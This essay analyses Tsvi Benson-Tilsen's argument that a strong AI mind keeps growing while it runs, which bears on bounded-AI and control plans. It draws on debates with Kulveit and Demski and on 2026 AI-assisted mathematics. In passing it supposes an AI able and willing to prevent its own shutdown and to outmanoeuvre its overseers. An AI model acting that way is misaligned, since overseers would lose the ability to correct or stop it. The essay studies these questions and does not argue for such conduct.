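# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity" and the case against bounded AI

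## What the post says and the terms it uses

*A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* is a short 2023 essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes online as tsvibt. He expects that an AI that has become much more capable than people would keep gaining understanding for as long as it runs, because the process that gave it new understanding is part of how it works from moment to moment. If so, nobody could stop the AI's growth while keeping it working.

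The essay opens with its argument in three sentences: a very strong mind comes from a trajectory of creativity; that trajectory is difficult to separate from the mind's operation; so a strong mind keeps moving along it for as long as it is active. "Strong" is comparative and means much more capable than the surrounding minds, including existing humans. Operation means using abilities the mind already has, as when a literate person reads a letter, rather than gaining new ones. A mind is on a trajectory of creativity when, in Benson-Tilsen's phrase, "something about the mind implies" that it generates understanding new both to itself and to its surroundings. This wording requires the kind of mind that keeps making discoveries, so one lucky discovery is not enough.

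Benson-Tilsen argues all this tentatively, introducing the middle step with "I suspect" and calling his reasons for it "gestures". He offers no experiment or formal model, and he gives no speed or upper limit for the growth. His conclusion covers the AI only "as long as it is active", so it leaves open the option of turning the whole AI off, which he grants is simple until the AI is both able and willing to prevent it.

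Benson-Tilsen's argument, if sound, applies whatever the AI wants, even to a mind with no interest in self-improvement, because the growth would come from the mind's ordinary work. This differs from a more familiar argument in AI safety, which holds that an AI with almost any goal would have a motive to improve itself because being more capable would help it reach the goal.

He finished the essay on 29 January 2023 and published it on his own blog. On 14 May 2023 he crossposted it to LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long written about AI risk. It also appears on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley known for theoretical work on AI alignment. Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, a short biography from those years, says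 he joined in June 2017, and the notes to a Doom Debates podcast interview, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), say he stayed for seven years. He worked on the foundations of rational agency, including how a reasoner should treat mathematical statements it cannot yet prove or disprove, and which ways of making decisions it would keep if it could rewrite itself.

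He has since co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which works to advance human germline engineering, genetic changes or selection that affect future children. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, its fundraising appeal, presents this technology as the most feasible way to raise human intelligence, and therefore a high priority for reducing the existential risk from AI. In the interview, Benson-Tilsen also argued that people must stop developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

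### Structure, novelty and creativity

The essay's vocabulary comes largely from an earlier piece, *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (tsvibt, 2022), completed on 26 June 2022. Benson-Tilsen reasons there that when a mind understands something, something in the mind must do the understanding. He calls this structure, and admits that this is close to a mere definition. An element is any piece of structure, at any level of description. He lists close to ninety examples, including concepts, skills, habits of inference, memories, metaphors, goals, emotions and algorithms. Elements overlap, control one another, get copied and modified, and take part together in tasks.

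Benson-Tilsen deliberately uses "element" loosely and warns that it is not really a type, so a general statement about elements may make sense for some of them and no sense for others. For example, we can say when a person's skill at chess came into being, but it is much less clear that we can say this of a proposition, if propositions exist independently of anyone who thinks them. To test a claim such as "elements of a mind tend to stay open to revision," a reader therefore has to ask each time which elements it covers.

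Benson-Tilsen uses "novelty" to mean structure that is new to a given mind, and "creativity" to mean the mind's own production of that structure, as opposed to copying it. In his example, someone who watches a car go fast but knows nothing of gears or of the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas has encountered novelty without acquiring it. They could then acquire it by copying from other minds, if they look up how engines work, or by creativity, if they take an engine apart and figure it out alone. Most learning falls somewhere between the two, with a heavy share of copying. He also counts biological evolution and automated proof search, in which a program searches for proofs of mathematical statements, as creative, though neither is a mind.

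He also borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of inference into three kinds. Abduction forms a new hypothesis or concept, deduction works out what follows from it, and induction selects among hypotheses by checking those consequences against data. All three can involve novelty, and in practice they overlap, since people form hypotheses using concepts that survived earlier testing. But abduction is the most creative, because an attempt at it fails if it yields nothing new to the reasoner.

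If understanding only has to be "new to a given mind", a schoolchild who works out unaided that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles has been creative, even though geometers have known the result for more than two thousand years. The 2023 essay is about a mind that overtakes everyone else, so Benson-Tilsen uses a stricter standard, understanding that is novel for all the surrounding minds. A mind can catch up with its teachers by copying them, but it has to produce for itself any understanding that no other mind has yet.

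### The source of new understanding

If a mind produces new structure, that structure comes from an element or a collection of elements, which Benson-Tilsen calls the *ex quo* (Latin for "out of which"). The proximal ex quo is the direct source, and the distal ex quo is an indirect one.

Benson-Tilsen's example is a thought that occurs to a person. The proximal ex quo is the person's mental context at that moment, together with what Benson-Tilsen calls the "dark matter" of the abduction. This is structure that must be present, given what it produces, but that nobody can describe, much as people can walk without being able to say how they do it. The development of that person's brain is an intermediate ex quo. The distal ex quo is human evolution, which produced the kind of creature that has such thoughts.

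The distinction matters because stopping one source need not stop another. Evolution produced human scientists, but they would go on making discoveries if genetic evolution in humans ended tomorrow, because science comes directly from human thought and investigation. Anyone who hopes to halt a mind's growth therefore has to know which source that growth depends on.

### Training, running and the off switch

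Benson-Tilsen thought the answer was plain for the AI systems of January 2023, because of how engineers make them. A neural network is in effect a very large formula whose output depends on numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is useless until training changes them. A training program runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Benson-Tilsen calls the small changes "tweaks" and the whole process a search, since it amounts to looking among possible networks for one that performs well.

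When the developers end the training, the network's weights stay fixed. From then on, people only run the network, which means they supply an input and the computer uses the formula to calculate an output. The output may vary between runs if the software includes an element of chance, but the formula stays the same.

In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the training process is the distal ex quo of a neural network's abilities. A more proximal one is the set of features the network has already built up during training. These determine which further tweak will be an improvement, much as the words a child already knows affect which sentence will teach the child a new one. Engineers can set up the training without understanding much about this inner accumulation. But they can still stop it, because in current systems almost all of the creativity depends on the training apparatus, which is separate from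 the running of the finished network. He allows for a little creativity in a single run of an image generator or a language model, where familiar elements meet and may produce something new, but he considers the amount small and thinks the result is kept about as briefly as possible. One commenter on the essay took language models as a counterexample to the wider argument because they do a good deal of reasoning and then discard it.

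This leads to the essay's central question, "can an AI's improvement be shut down, without shutting down the AI?" Benson-Tilsen's answer for the systems of the time was yes. "Just stop tweaking the system", he writes, and it will behave as a fixed function that does not supply "earth-shaking capabilities". The claim about capabilities is a judgement about the networks of early 2023, and it could become outdated even if an untweaked system still behaved as a fixed function. For a strong mind, he suspects the answer is no. Such a mind would have a source of new understanding inside it, as a scientist does. Ending its training would then resemble ending human evolution, in that it would remove the distal source of understanding but leave the proximal one at work.

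### Bounded AI and the neighbouring essays

A bounded AI is one meant to be useful while its capability stays below a level judged dangerous. For instance, its makers might want it to do first-rate research without ever becoming able to outmanoeuvre the people who oversee it. Benson-Tilsen does not use the term, and the essay names no plan of this sort, so its bearing on such plans is an inference. If the AI has to be a strong mind to do the work its makers want, and if a strong mind keeps gaining understanding while it runs, then its capability will not stay where they set it. The inference also depends on the added understanding being of a kind that makes the AI more dangerous, since an AI could learn a great deal about an obscure species of grass without becoming more of a threat.

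*Wildfire of strategicness*, another post from the same year, collected on the tsvibt blog (2023), comes closer to the subject. In it he doubts that anyone could build a mind that puts many difficult goals within reach, across diverse fields, without that mind itself having large and growing effects on the world. He then supposes that someone does, and suggests that the result is like a prairie where dry grass piles up year after year. If a few elements of the mind began to choose actions to bring about some long-term outcome, they could recruit all the surrounding elements, which by assumption are very good at making goals achievable.

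*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, a later argument by Benson-Tilsen, also starts from the idea that capability requires a continuing source of understanding. Its subject is reflective stability. A feature of a mind is reflectively stable if it survives the changes the mind makes to itself. He argues that a highly capable mind has a source of knowledge, that this source involves deep change, and that under the pressure of strong goals, most features of a mind undergoing deep change will not last unless something makes them last. A safety limit would be one of the features at risk. This argument goes well beyond the 2023 essay, which is about whether growth continues and barely discusses goals.

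Benson-Tilsen completed *The voyage of novelty* on 17 January 2023, twelve days before he finished the essay. In it, he addresses why anybody would build an AI that creates new understanding, if that is where the trouble starts. He writes that people want AGI to understand things they have not yet understood, which requires a creative search that takes in ideas and ways of thinking no human has had. He calls the voyage fraught because nobody understands how novelty and control are related within a mind.

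Benson-Tilsen had made the same claim about the purpose of AGI in 2022, but added then that it might be false. He suggested that solving some very large combinatorial problem, comparable to playing Go well or designing a protein by brute search against an explicit criterion, might be enough to end the period of acute danger. He did not know of such a problem, but if one exists, an AI could solve it by searching through possibilities, and its makers would not need a strong mind.

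## The argument from strength to continued growth, step by step

Benson-Tilsen does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind far more capable than the minds around it cannot have copied its understanding from them, so it must have created it.
2. Whatever carried the mind that far will probably carry it much further.
3. The mind's creating is hard to separate from its operation.
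4. So the mind goes on growing for as long as it runs.

Most of the essay defends premise 3. Only one sentence covers premise 2, although how much growth to expect depends mainly on it.

### Where a strong mind's understanding comes from

One reader commented that they did not understand the first premise well enough to evaluate it or the rest of the essay. They were puzzled by the sentence saying that a mind overtakes the others by being on a trajectory of creativity. Benson-Tilsen replied that if a mind comes to understand a great deal, there are probably some "compact reasons" for this, meaning a few causes rather than thousands of unrelated accidents. Copying from other minds could be one such cause, but it cannot explain how a mind becomes much more capable than all the others, assuming that much greater capability requires much more understanding. There must then be some other cause,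 and he calls that situation a "trajectory of creativity".

This is an argument by elimination, and it depends heavily on the word "compact". Winning one lottery takes only luck, but someone who wins a hundred probably has a method, and we would expect them to win again.

The assumption about capability is open to doubt, however. A mind might outperform everyone around it by thinking faster, or by copying from thousands of specialists until it knows more than any one of them. Raymond Arnold put a similar view to Benson-Tilsen in an exchange in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, a page of Benson-Tilsen's forum comments. Arnold thinks creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very smart people are faster, handle more complexity at a time, have better concepts to combine, and search more efficiently for the relevant ones. Benson-Tilsen answered that differences between people are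 less informative about what matters in human intelligence. He guesses that nearly all children have nearly all of it, and that adults don't appreciate how much a child does in constructing a world.

Premise 1 could hold even if Arnold is right, because a new combination of old concepts still counts as new structure. His view matters more for premise 2. There is no special reason to expect a mind that got ahead through speed to get faster as it works. But Arnold's better concepts include concepts for making better concepts, and a mind with that sort of advantage could use it to improve further.

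The elimination also leaves open where the other cause is. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, so it did not copy its understanding of those games from people. Yet that understanding came from the training process and stopped growing when the developers stopped the training. AlphaZero is not a strong mind, since it can play only a few games, and *The voyage of novelty* describes it as safe for people to handle for that reason. To rule out a much broader system of the same kind, whose understanding is not copied but stops growing when training stops, Benson-Tilsen must also claim that a strong mind contains a source of new understanding. He argues for this under premise 3.

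### Whether the growth goes much further

A compact cause of growth can stop operating. For example, children grow several centimetres a year for more than a decade, for reasons biologists can state briefly, and then stop. So even if a strong mind's past growth had a single steady cause, we would need to know something about that cause before predicting much more growth.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect levelling-off in a 2024 thread under Benson-Tilsen's post on reflective stability. Kulveit wrote that enlarging a mind usually brings diminishing returns on the resources used, until it becomes better to have several minds that specialise and trade with one another. He attributed this to physical constraints. Energy is limited, and storing or changing information uses some of it. Wires also take resources, so computations that depend on each other tend to gather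 in one place, as they do in brain regions and industrial hubs.

Kulveit was responding to a point that Benson-Tilsen had already made in a September 2023 essay he had linked in the thread, *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* (tsvibt, 2023). The essay examines the idea that a strong mind would naturally be a coalition of smaller agents, which keeps admitting new agents for the sake of what they understand. Benson-Tilsen grants that human society works somewhat like this, but he attributes it to the fact that "humans have a fixed skull size", or more generally to a low upper limit on how much intelligence can be concentrated in one place. Because of that limit, humanity gets strong new ideas mainly by making new people. If a few people could enlarge their own minds indefinitely, they could come up with the ideas themselves and would not need the rest.

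An AI has no skull, and *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* (tsvibt, 2023) says that minds which work like human minds but run on computers would be "very scalable". Kulveit agreed with the spirit of the point about skulls, but he thought the pressure towards specialisation was extremely general. He wrote that if cells could keep growing and stay efficient, there would be no multicellular organisms, and that if programs could, his laptop would run one enormous kernel (the core program of an operating system) instead of many separate packages.

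Kulveit's examples are about size, while premise 2 is about understanding, which can keep growing after size stops. A person's brain reaches its full size long before the person stops learning. His examples also leave room for groups to grow a great deal, as when small cells formed animals made of trillions of them. If AI minds specialised and traded, each might stop improving at some point while the group went on making discoveries, as human science has. So his objection is a good reason to doubt that one mind would get far ahead by itself, but a weaker reason to expect AI as a whole to stay at a given level. Keeping an AI bounded would require limiting the group as well as each member.

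Benson-Tilsen could also reply with an objection from the 2023 essay. He finds it strange to assume "only middle-sized agency", meaning that some agents are strong enough to find difficult understanding, yet something keeps them from getting too strong. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to surpass all humans and then stop improving soon afterwards, since they need to explain why the limit would fall there. The physical constraints Kulveit describes explain why there might be a limit, but not where it is, and neither writer offers a measurement.

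Whether a mind keeps growing also depends on what it studies. A mind that only plays chess may run out of things worth learning about chess. *The voyage of novelty* contrasts such games with science, in which people reorganise their thoughts to describe an "unboundedly expanding range of phenomena". A scientific mind would therefore not stop because it had nothing left to learn. Its growth could still become very slow if each discovery took more work than the one before.

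### Why creating is hard to separate from operating

Benson-Tilsen gives three reasons for premise 3, and they are reasons for rather different things.

Benson-Tilsen first observes that people can make something without understanding how it works. Someone who set up an evolutionary process that produced humans would not then know how humans do science. The same goes for engineers who train neural networks. If the makers do not know where a mind's new ideas come from, they cannot neatly remove the source.

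This point is about the makers' ignorance, but people can sometimes switch something off without understanding it. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked. Benson-Tilsen concedes that we can suppress some human creativity while keeping some of the mind's operation, for example with sedatives or by punishing people for being creative, though only "in a haphazard way". A sedated scientist makes few discoveries but is not much use for routine work either. His observation therefore supports the claim that a crude method would probably damage the abilities the makers wanted to keep.

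His next reason is that a strong mind would have found its own source of creativity. Nobody understands creativity well enough to program it explicitly, so if people make a strong mind, they will do it by making something that works out for itself how to create. What it learns will include ways of learning. For example, a mathematics student who learns to test claims on extreme cases can use that habit to solve today's exercise and also to discover things no teacher has mentioned. Benson-Tilsen expects many elements of a strong mind to be useful in both ways. He compares them to the parts of a well-kept codebase, which perform their present function and are also easy for programmers to understand, modify and extend. Removing whatever produces new skills would therefore also remove parts of existing ones.

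Benson-Tilsen explained this further in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity*. A commenter had compared stopping a network's training to freezing human evolution. Benson-Tilsen thought this was a good comparison, but with an important difference. Evolution produced creatures that figure out how to figure things out, and it is hard to get a human to do the figuring out without also getting better at it. If neural networks ever become strong minds, he wrote, it will be because training found a network with its own internal "figure-stuff-out figure-outer". Much of the network's most advanced ability would then have come from this internal process rather than from training. He added that he would be surprised if this happened with the exact architectures he knew of at the time.

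This reason does the most to fill the gap AlphaZero exposed, but it depends on a claim he gives little argument for. He writes that learning "beyond a certain point has to be online learning", meaning learning while the system is in use, but he does not say where that point is. If a separate training phase could produce a strong mind, it might not need to keep learning afterwards, and its makers might be able to run it without any further growth.

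### Using an idea and creating one

The longest part of Benson-Tilsen's case concerns what minds do when they apply ideas they already have. His example is "good development" in chess. Beginners learn to bring their pieces out early and avoid blocking them in. A player still has to work out what this means in the position on the board, and may find that a move that blocks a bishop is best because it prevents an important plan of the opponent's.

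The Queen's Gambit Declined, a common opening, is an example. Both players push the pawn in front of their queen two squares, and White then attacks Black's pawn with a second pawn. White wants to trade pawns there, draw out the black queen and gain time by chasing it. Black can reply by moving the pawn in front of the king one square. This opens a path for one bishop and lets Black recapture with a pawn, so the queen can stay at home, but it also shuts in the other bishop, which looks like bad development. To see that the move is good, a player who does not know the opening has to apply the advice "develop your pieces" by working out which pieces the move blocks and which it frees, and then weigh this against White's plan.

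Benson-Tilsen argues that applying a general idea requires this kind of work, which is also a substantial part of creating a new one. The player may gain a better concept of development, one that allows for a blocked bishop when the centre is at stake. But the player could also choose the right move, forget the reasoning and be no better at the next game. Benson-Tilsen admits that this is imaginable, but calls it "a delicate, probably unnatural carving". The main dispute over the essay is whether language models already work this way. The chess example shows a mind producing something new in ordinary play, but leaves open whether the mind keeps it.

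In other examples he gives, the new material does stay. To reuse a solution, a mind has to record the contexts in which it is relevant, and other elements adjust to its presence. These small changes can add up, much as people wear a path across a lawn by walking where it suits them. His largest example is the origin of writing. Early scripts such as Egyptian hieroglyphs and Mesopotamian cuneiform mixed signs for words with signs for sounds, rather than using pictures of ideas. Scribes sometimes combined the two, for example by writing "speaking" with the sign for "mouth" and a sign for a word that began with the right sound. This relies on the rebus principle, in which a writer uses the sign for one word to record the sound of another. Benson-Tilsen speculates that whole scripts grew out of many small solutions, each a way to record a particular piece of speech with the signs at hand. He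 sees no clear line between using existing signs and inventing new ones.

Writing is a good example of ordinary use adding up to a major invention. But it took many people a long time, and the example includes retention, because clay and stone kept each solution for the next scribe to copy. It may also illustrate levelling-off, because once a script could record whatever people said, scribes had less reason to extend it.

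The concept of a function has a similar history. Mathematicians once thought of a function mainly as a formula, and later as any rule that assigns one output to each input. They stretched the concept repeatedly while using it, and Benson-Tilsen notes that they always kept much of its earlier character, such as being able to feed one function's output into another. This is evidence that ideas in use stay open to revision, though not every use revises them. Engineers, for example, work with functions every day without changing the concept.

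After these examples, he cautions that separating the use of established knowledge from the handling of new problems "would require understanding more". He does not claim that they are the same ability. Premise 3 is therefore partly a claim about what people currently know how to do. If researchers came to understand creativity much better, they might learn to separate the two.

### What follows if they cannot be separated

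Suppose that premise 3 is true and a strong mind cannot operate without exercising its creativity. The conclusion that it "grows for as long as it runs" could still mean any of three things:

- the mind's operation produces some novelty;
- the mind retains some of that novelty;
- the mind's growth takes it far beyond its present level.

Premise 3 leads directly to the production of novelty, and the chess example supports it well. Retention of that novelty needs further support. Some comes from the claims that advanced learning has to happen during use and that the same elements both exercise old skills and produce new ones. Premise 1 also shows that something retained novelty in the past, or the mind would never have become strong, but this might have been a training process that has since ended. Only premise 2 states that the mind will grow far beyond its present level, and it is qualified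 with "probably". The essay's closing statement, that the mind goes on "gaining more and more understanding", would be true even of a mind that learned one minor fact a year.

A toy model with made-up numbers, not taken from Benson-Tilsen, makes the difference easier to see. Let a mind's ability, *c*, start at 100. Each task yields an amount of novelty, *d*, and the mind keeps a share of it, *r*, so *c* rises by *r* × *d* after each task.

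| Novelty from each task (*d*) | Share kept (*r*) | *c* after 100 tasks | *c* after 1,000 tasks | *c* after 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 110 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 10 at first, shrinking by 1% per task | 0.1 | 163 | 200 | 200 |
| 1% of current *c* | 0.1 | 111 | 272 | about 2.2 million |

If the mind keeps nothing, its ability stays at 100 however creative each task is. If it keeps a tenth of a constant yield, it gains 100 points every thousand tasks. With a shrinking yield, it levels off at 200, because it keeps a tenth of a lifetime total of 1,000 points of novelty. If the yield is 1% of current ability, keeping a tenth raises ability by 0.1% per task, so ability doubles about every 700 tasks.

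In all four cases the mind creates something whenever it operates, so we cannot tell from inseparability alone which case applies. In the three where it keeps a tenth, it also continues to grow as long as it runs. Even the mind that levels off never completely stops growing, though its gains soon become too small to matter. A plan for bounded AI could perhaps work with that mind, if 200 were a safe level, but not with the one that keeps doubling.

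The claim that a strong mind learns how to learn is the best reason to expect something like the doubling case, since each improvement would then make later ones easier. *The voyage of novelty* distinguishes novelty that fits into the mind as one more item, such as the skill of opening a car door, from novelty that changes how the mind works throughout, such as a habit of investigating boundaries that it applies automatically in many contexts. A mind that gained only separate skills might improve at a steady rate, while novelty of the second kind could increase what it gained from everything it did afterwards. But the remaining problems may also get harder. If they get harder faster than the mind gets better at solving them, it will gain less from each task even though it has become a better learner.

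Early results might not show which case we were in. After 100 tasks in the toy model, the mind that will level off is well ahead, at 163. The steady one is at 110 and the doubling one is at 111, so someone measuring those two could easily take them for the same kind of system.

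## Whether learning can be switched off: the objection from language models

Benson-Tilsen conceded that an AI system from January 2023, once frozen, was a fixed function without "earth-shaking capabilities". He expected a strong mind to be different, because doing creative work without keeping any trace of it would take "a delicate, probably unnatural carving". Language models with fixed weights seem to do this every day, and by 2026 some were producing new mathematics.

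### Reasoning that models throw away

A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the remark about carving meant that the neural networks of the time did not work this way, and thought that they did. A language model writes its reply piece by piece and calculates each piece from all the text so far, so early reasoning can shape the rest of the reply. But the next conversation starts from the same weights, without that reasoning. The commenter concluded that the carving was "not so delicate", and perhaps not so unnatural.

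This is a strong objection because engineers only had to stop the training, without finding a fine boundary inside the network.

Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt (2023), replied on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay. He thinks that to perform some language tasks, people have to do something that is also crucial to what makes them smart, and that a language model doesn't do it even when it performs the same tasks well. On this view, the models have not separated creative work from its traces, because they reached the answer without doing the work. The reply saves the claim about carving, but it would fail if a model produced something that clearly required creative work.

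Another response in the LessWrong thread was that no current AI was a strong mind. The commenter also predicted that language models would gain long-term memory, because it is a natural improvement and GPT-4 would already suggest it if someone asked how to improve such systems. Early programs that ran GPT-4 in a loop, such as AutoGPT, could not yet make the improvement on their own, but later ones probably would. Eventually it would be hard to get comparable performance from a system without memory.

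The next comment pointed out that memory can also accumulate "weirdness". Microsoft had shortened conversations with its Bing chatbot because long ones made it behave strangely, though longer ones were technically possible. Developers therefore had incentives both to extend memory and to limit it.

This leaves a weaker claim than the essay's. The thread suggests that developers may easily be able to separate a mind's learning from its operation by turning retention off whenever they like, but that this would make the system less useful.

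The first objector had also taken the essay to mean that current AI technology would not lead to strong minds. Benson-Tilsen denied this, because training might find a network that could keep learning how to learn on its own. But such a network would still need somewhere to store what it learned. If its weights were fixed and it had no other memory, it could improve during a session but would start the next one from scratch.

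### Originating an idea and copying one

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated related questions with Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argued that AGI was not extremely likely within ten years. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%.

Benson-Tilsen again distinguished creating an idea, which he now called originating it, from copying one. He thinks children largely work out for themselves what a chair is, and then attach the word "chair" to that concept. He claimed that language models and image generators do not do this. He also claimed that they could not easily learn to do it from human writing, because mathematicians publish their results and leave out most of the false starts and discarded ideas that led to them.

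Demski agreed with much of this. He could use a language model as an interactive textbook on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a new way. Its proofs of new theorems usually contained a logical error, and the errors in newer versions were only harder to spot. Still, he thought the models were slightly creative and would become more creative.

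His main reason was that developers kept finding better training methods. A model that only imitates human text is limited by what people write. Training on human ratings raises the limit, at best, to what people can recognise as good. More recently, developers had begun giving models problems with checkable answers and training them on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Demski expected this to take models well past human performance wherever somebody can test the result. Benson-Tilsen replied that such tests are usually short and similar to one another, with clear feedback, so high scores are weak evidence of general intelligence.

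Language models train on far more text than any person reads, and Benson-Tilsen took this as a sign that they learn differently from people. Demski countered with the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on roughly as much language as a human learner gets. Some had matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski thought the result was good for such small budgets, and that a larger effort might match GPT-4.

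Finally, Demski argued that AI could take over the laborious parts of AI research, giving engineers more time to think so that they would find new methods sooner. Benson-Tilsen accepted that this would help, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that mattered, because he thought the ideas still missing were of a kind that most researchers never have.

All three of Demski's arguments concern what developers can build next. In the essay's terms, they describe a distal source of understanding, which people could shut off by stopping development. Only one part of the dialogue is about what a finished model can learn. Demski conceded that such learning was "quite limited", but he expected models to work with longer texts and eventually to invent new abstractions while solving a problem. Benson-Tilsen did not think that a language model of the existing kind would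 quickly form new concepts and reshape old ones, even if its training never stopped. If he was right, turning on continual learning would give such a model more knowledge without making it a strong mind.

Demski complained that this was "god-of-the-gaps arguing", in which whatever AI cannot yet do becomes the essence of intelligence. The worry is reasonable, but Benson-Tilsen did make some predictions. He thought that in the next few years language models probably would not do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data (he later considered 1,000 or 3,000 times). He also thought they probably would not come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians. In a separate discussion, he said he would think AGI was substantially closer if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human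 scientist's, and about as fast, in a field that needed them.

### New mathematics from models with fixed weights

*How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 survey of AI-assisted discoveries, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saying in April 2025 that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. The survey shows how quickly this went out of date. In February 2026, for example, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

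The computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) described another case that month in *Claude's Cycles*. His problem concerns a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points. Three arrows lead from each point, one to the next point in each direction, and they wrap around at the edges. Knuth had spent several weeks looking for a general way to divide all the arrows into three closed routes that each visit every point once, for any *m* above 2. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which found a construction for odd values of *m* after about an hour. Stappers checked it for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, and Knuth proved that it always works.

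Anthropic had released the model three weeks earlier, so its weights were presumably fixed. This counts against the second half of Benson-Tilsen's concession, because a system with fixed weights was doing original research. It is also harder to maintain that the model skips the creative work, unless this problem required none. The problem may have required less than it seemed to, because Knuth found that 760 different constructions of the same general type would work.

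A result on problem 1196 from a website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions comes closer to Benson-Tilsen's test. Mathematicians call a set of whole numbers primitive if no number in it divides another. To measure the size of such a set, they add up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the numbers are at least *x*, this sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The best earlier bound was about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proved the conjecture with a method "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro", an OpenAI model.

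The method starts with a number *n* and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime power. Each power of a prime *p* that divides *n* is chosen with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, for instance, the possible divisors are 2, 3 and 4, with probabilities log 2 / log 12, log 3 / log 12 and log 2 / log 12, or about 28%, 44% and 28%. The probabilities always add up to 1, because the logarithms of a number's prime factors add up to the logarithm of the number. Each number on the resulting path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. Suppose that, for some number *M*, random paths pass through each *a* with probability at least 1/(*M* *a* log *a*). The probabilities for a primitive set cannot add up to more than 1, so the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over the set is at most *M*. For sets of large numbers, the method brings *M* close to 1.

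The model produced the first proof in an autonomous run. The proof's ingredients were old, but mathematicians seem to have overlooked the approach since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a chess opening that players had missed because of human taste and convention. He and his coauthors also used the approach to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of a conjecture that specialists had regarded as a "master theorem" for the field.

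This looks at least partly like originating a mathematical concept. But people did much of the work of turning the proof into a general theory. For example, Terence Tao conjectured that the method had a natural replacement for the weight 1/(*a* log *a*), George Lowther proved that it did, and Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found the formula. One fruitful idea also falls well short of the "many" concepts at a human rate that Benson-Tilsen's standard requires. The result does count against the claim that language models only copy.

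Benson-Tilsen has changed his view on this slightly. He has said that some partial or impoverished concept formation by AI is plausible, though he would still be surprised if it produced many concepts as useful as human ones. When a commenter asked whether AI solutions to two other Erdős problems had changed his mind, he replied that they had changed it very little and that he found them hard to evaluate. He considers proving something new a much broader category than thinking of a concept that mathematicians then want to use. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from the models' reasoning and build theories on them.

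Other results from 2026 are larger, but they are weaker evidence than Knuth's about what a model with fixed weights can do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem "in one shot" in May, which suggests that it did not need lessons from earlier attempts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI announced that summer, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. He writes that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI used an internal version of a model it had not yet released, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had trained it further between attempts.

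### Memory outside the weights

Claude's success on Knuth's problem also depended on memory. Stappers told it to update a file called plan.md immediately after every program it ran. Claude went through 31 explorations, many of them dead ends. In the twentieth, it found a solution for one small grid but no general rule. After the twenty-fifth, it noted that this kind of search could not give a general construction. Two explorations later it had a near miss, but then showed that the approach could not work. In the thirtieth, it went back to the solution from the twentieth and noticed a simple pattern, which led to the answer.

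The weights did not have to change for this to happen. A language model calculates its output from its input, so it will respond differently if the input includes a record of what it has already tried. That record can be the earlier part of a long conversation, or a file that the model writes to and later reads. Similarly, a computer's processor keeps the same circuits for years while the files it works on accumulate. Benson-Tilsen's phrase "a fixed function" is therefore true of the weights, but not of a larger system that includes the record. That system can keep accumulating understanding after its developers "just stop tweaking" the network.

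This supports the prediction that retention would return because it is useful. It does not show that retention is inseparable from the model's operation, since Stappers could have deleted the file or told Claude not to keep one. Knuth reports that Stappers had to remind Claude "again and again" to record its progress, and that some results were lost when errors forced a restart. When Claude went on to even values of *m*, it eventually got stuck and could no longer write and run its programs correctly. Nobody established the cause, but the failure resembles the trouble with long Bing conversations, and it shows that a longer history does not always make a system better.

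Notes are also a limited form of learning. A model can record a failed method or a useful formula in a sentence, but it would struggle to write down a general improvement in judgement. Benson-Tilsen says that other elements of a human mind adjust to a new idea, but adding notes to a file does not change the model's network.

People can carry results from one system to another as well. GPT-5.4 Pro's work on primitive sets did not improve its weights, but the mathematicians kept the method and later used an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro to help prove the "master theorem". The second model could build on the first one's discovery because people had understood and supplied it. The people involved could have stopped this kind of growth, but freezing each model would not have.

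### Learning that changes the weights

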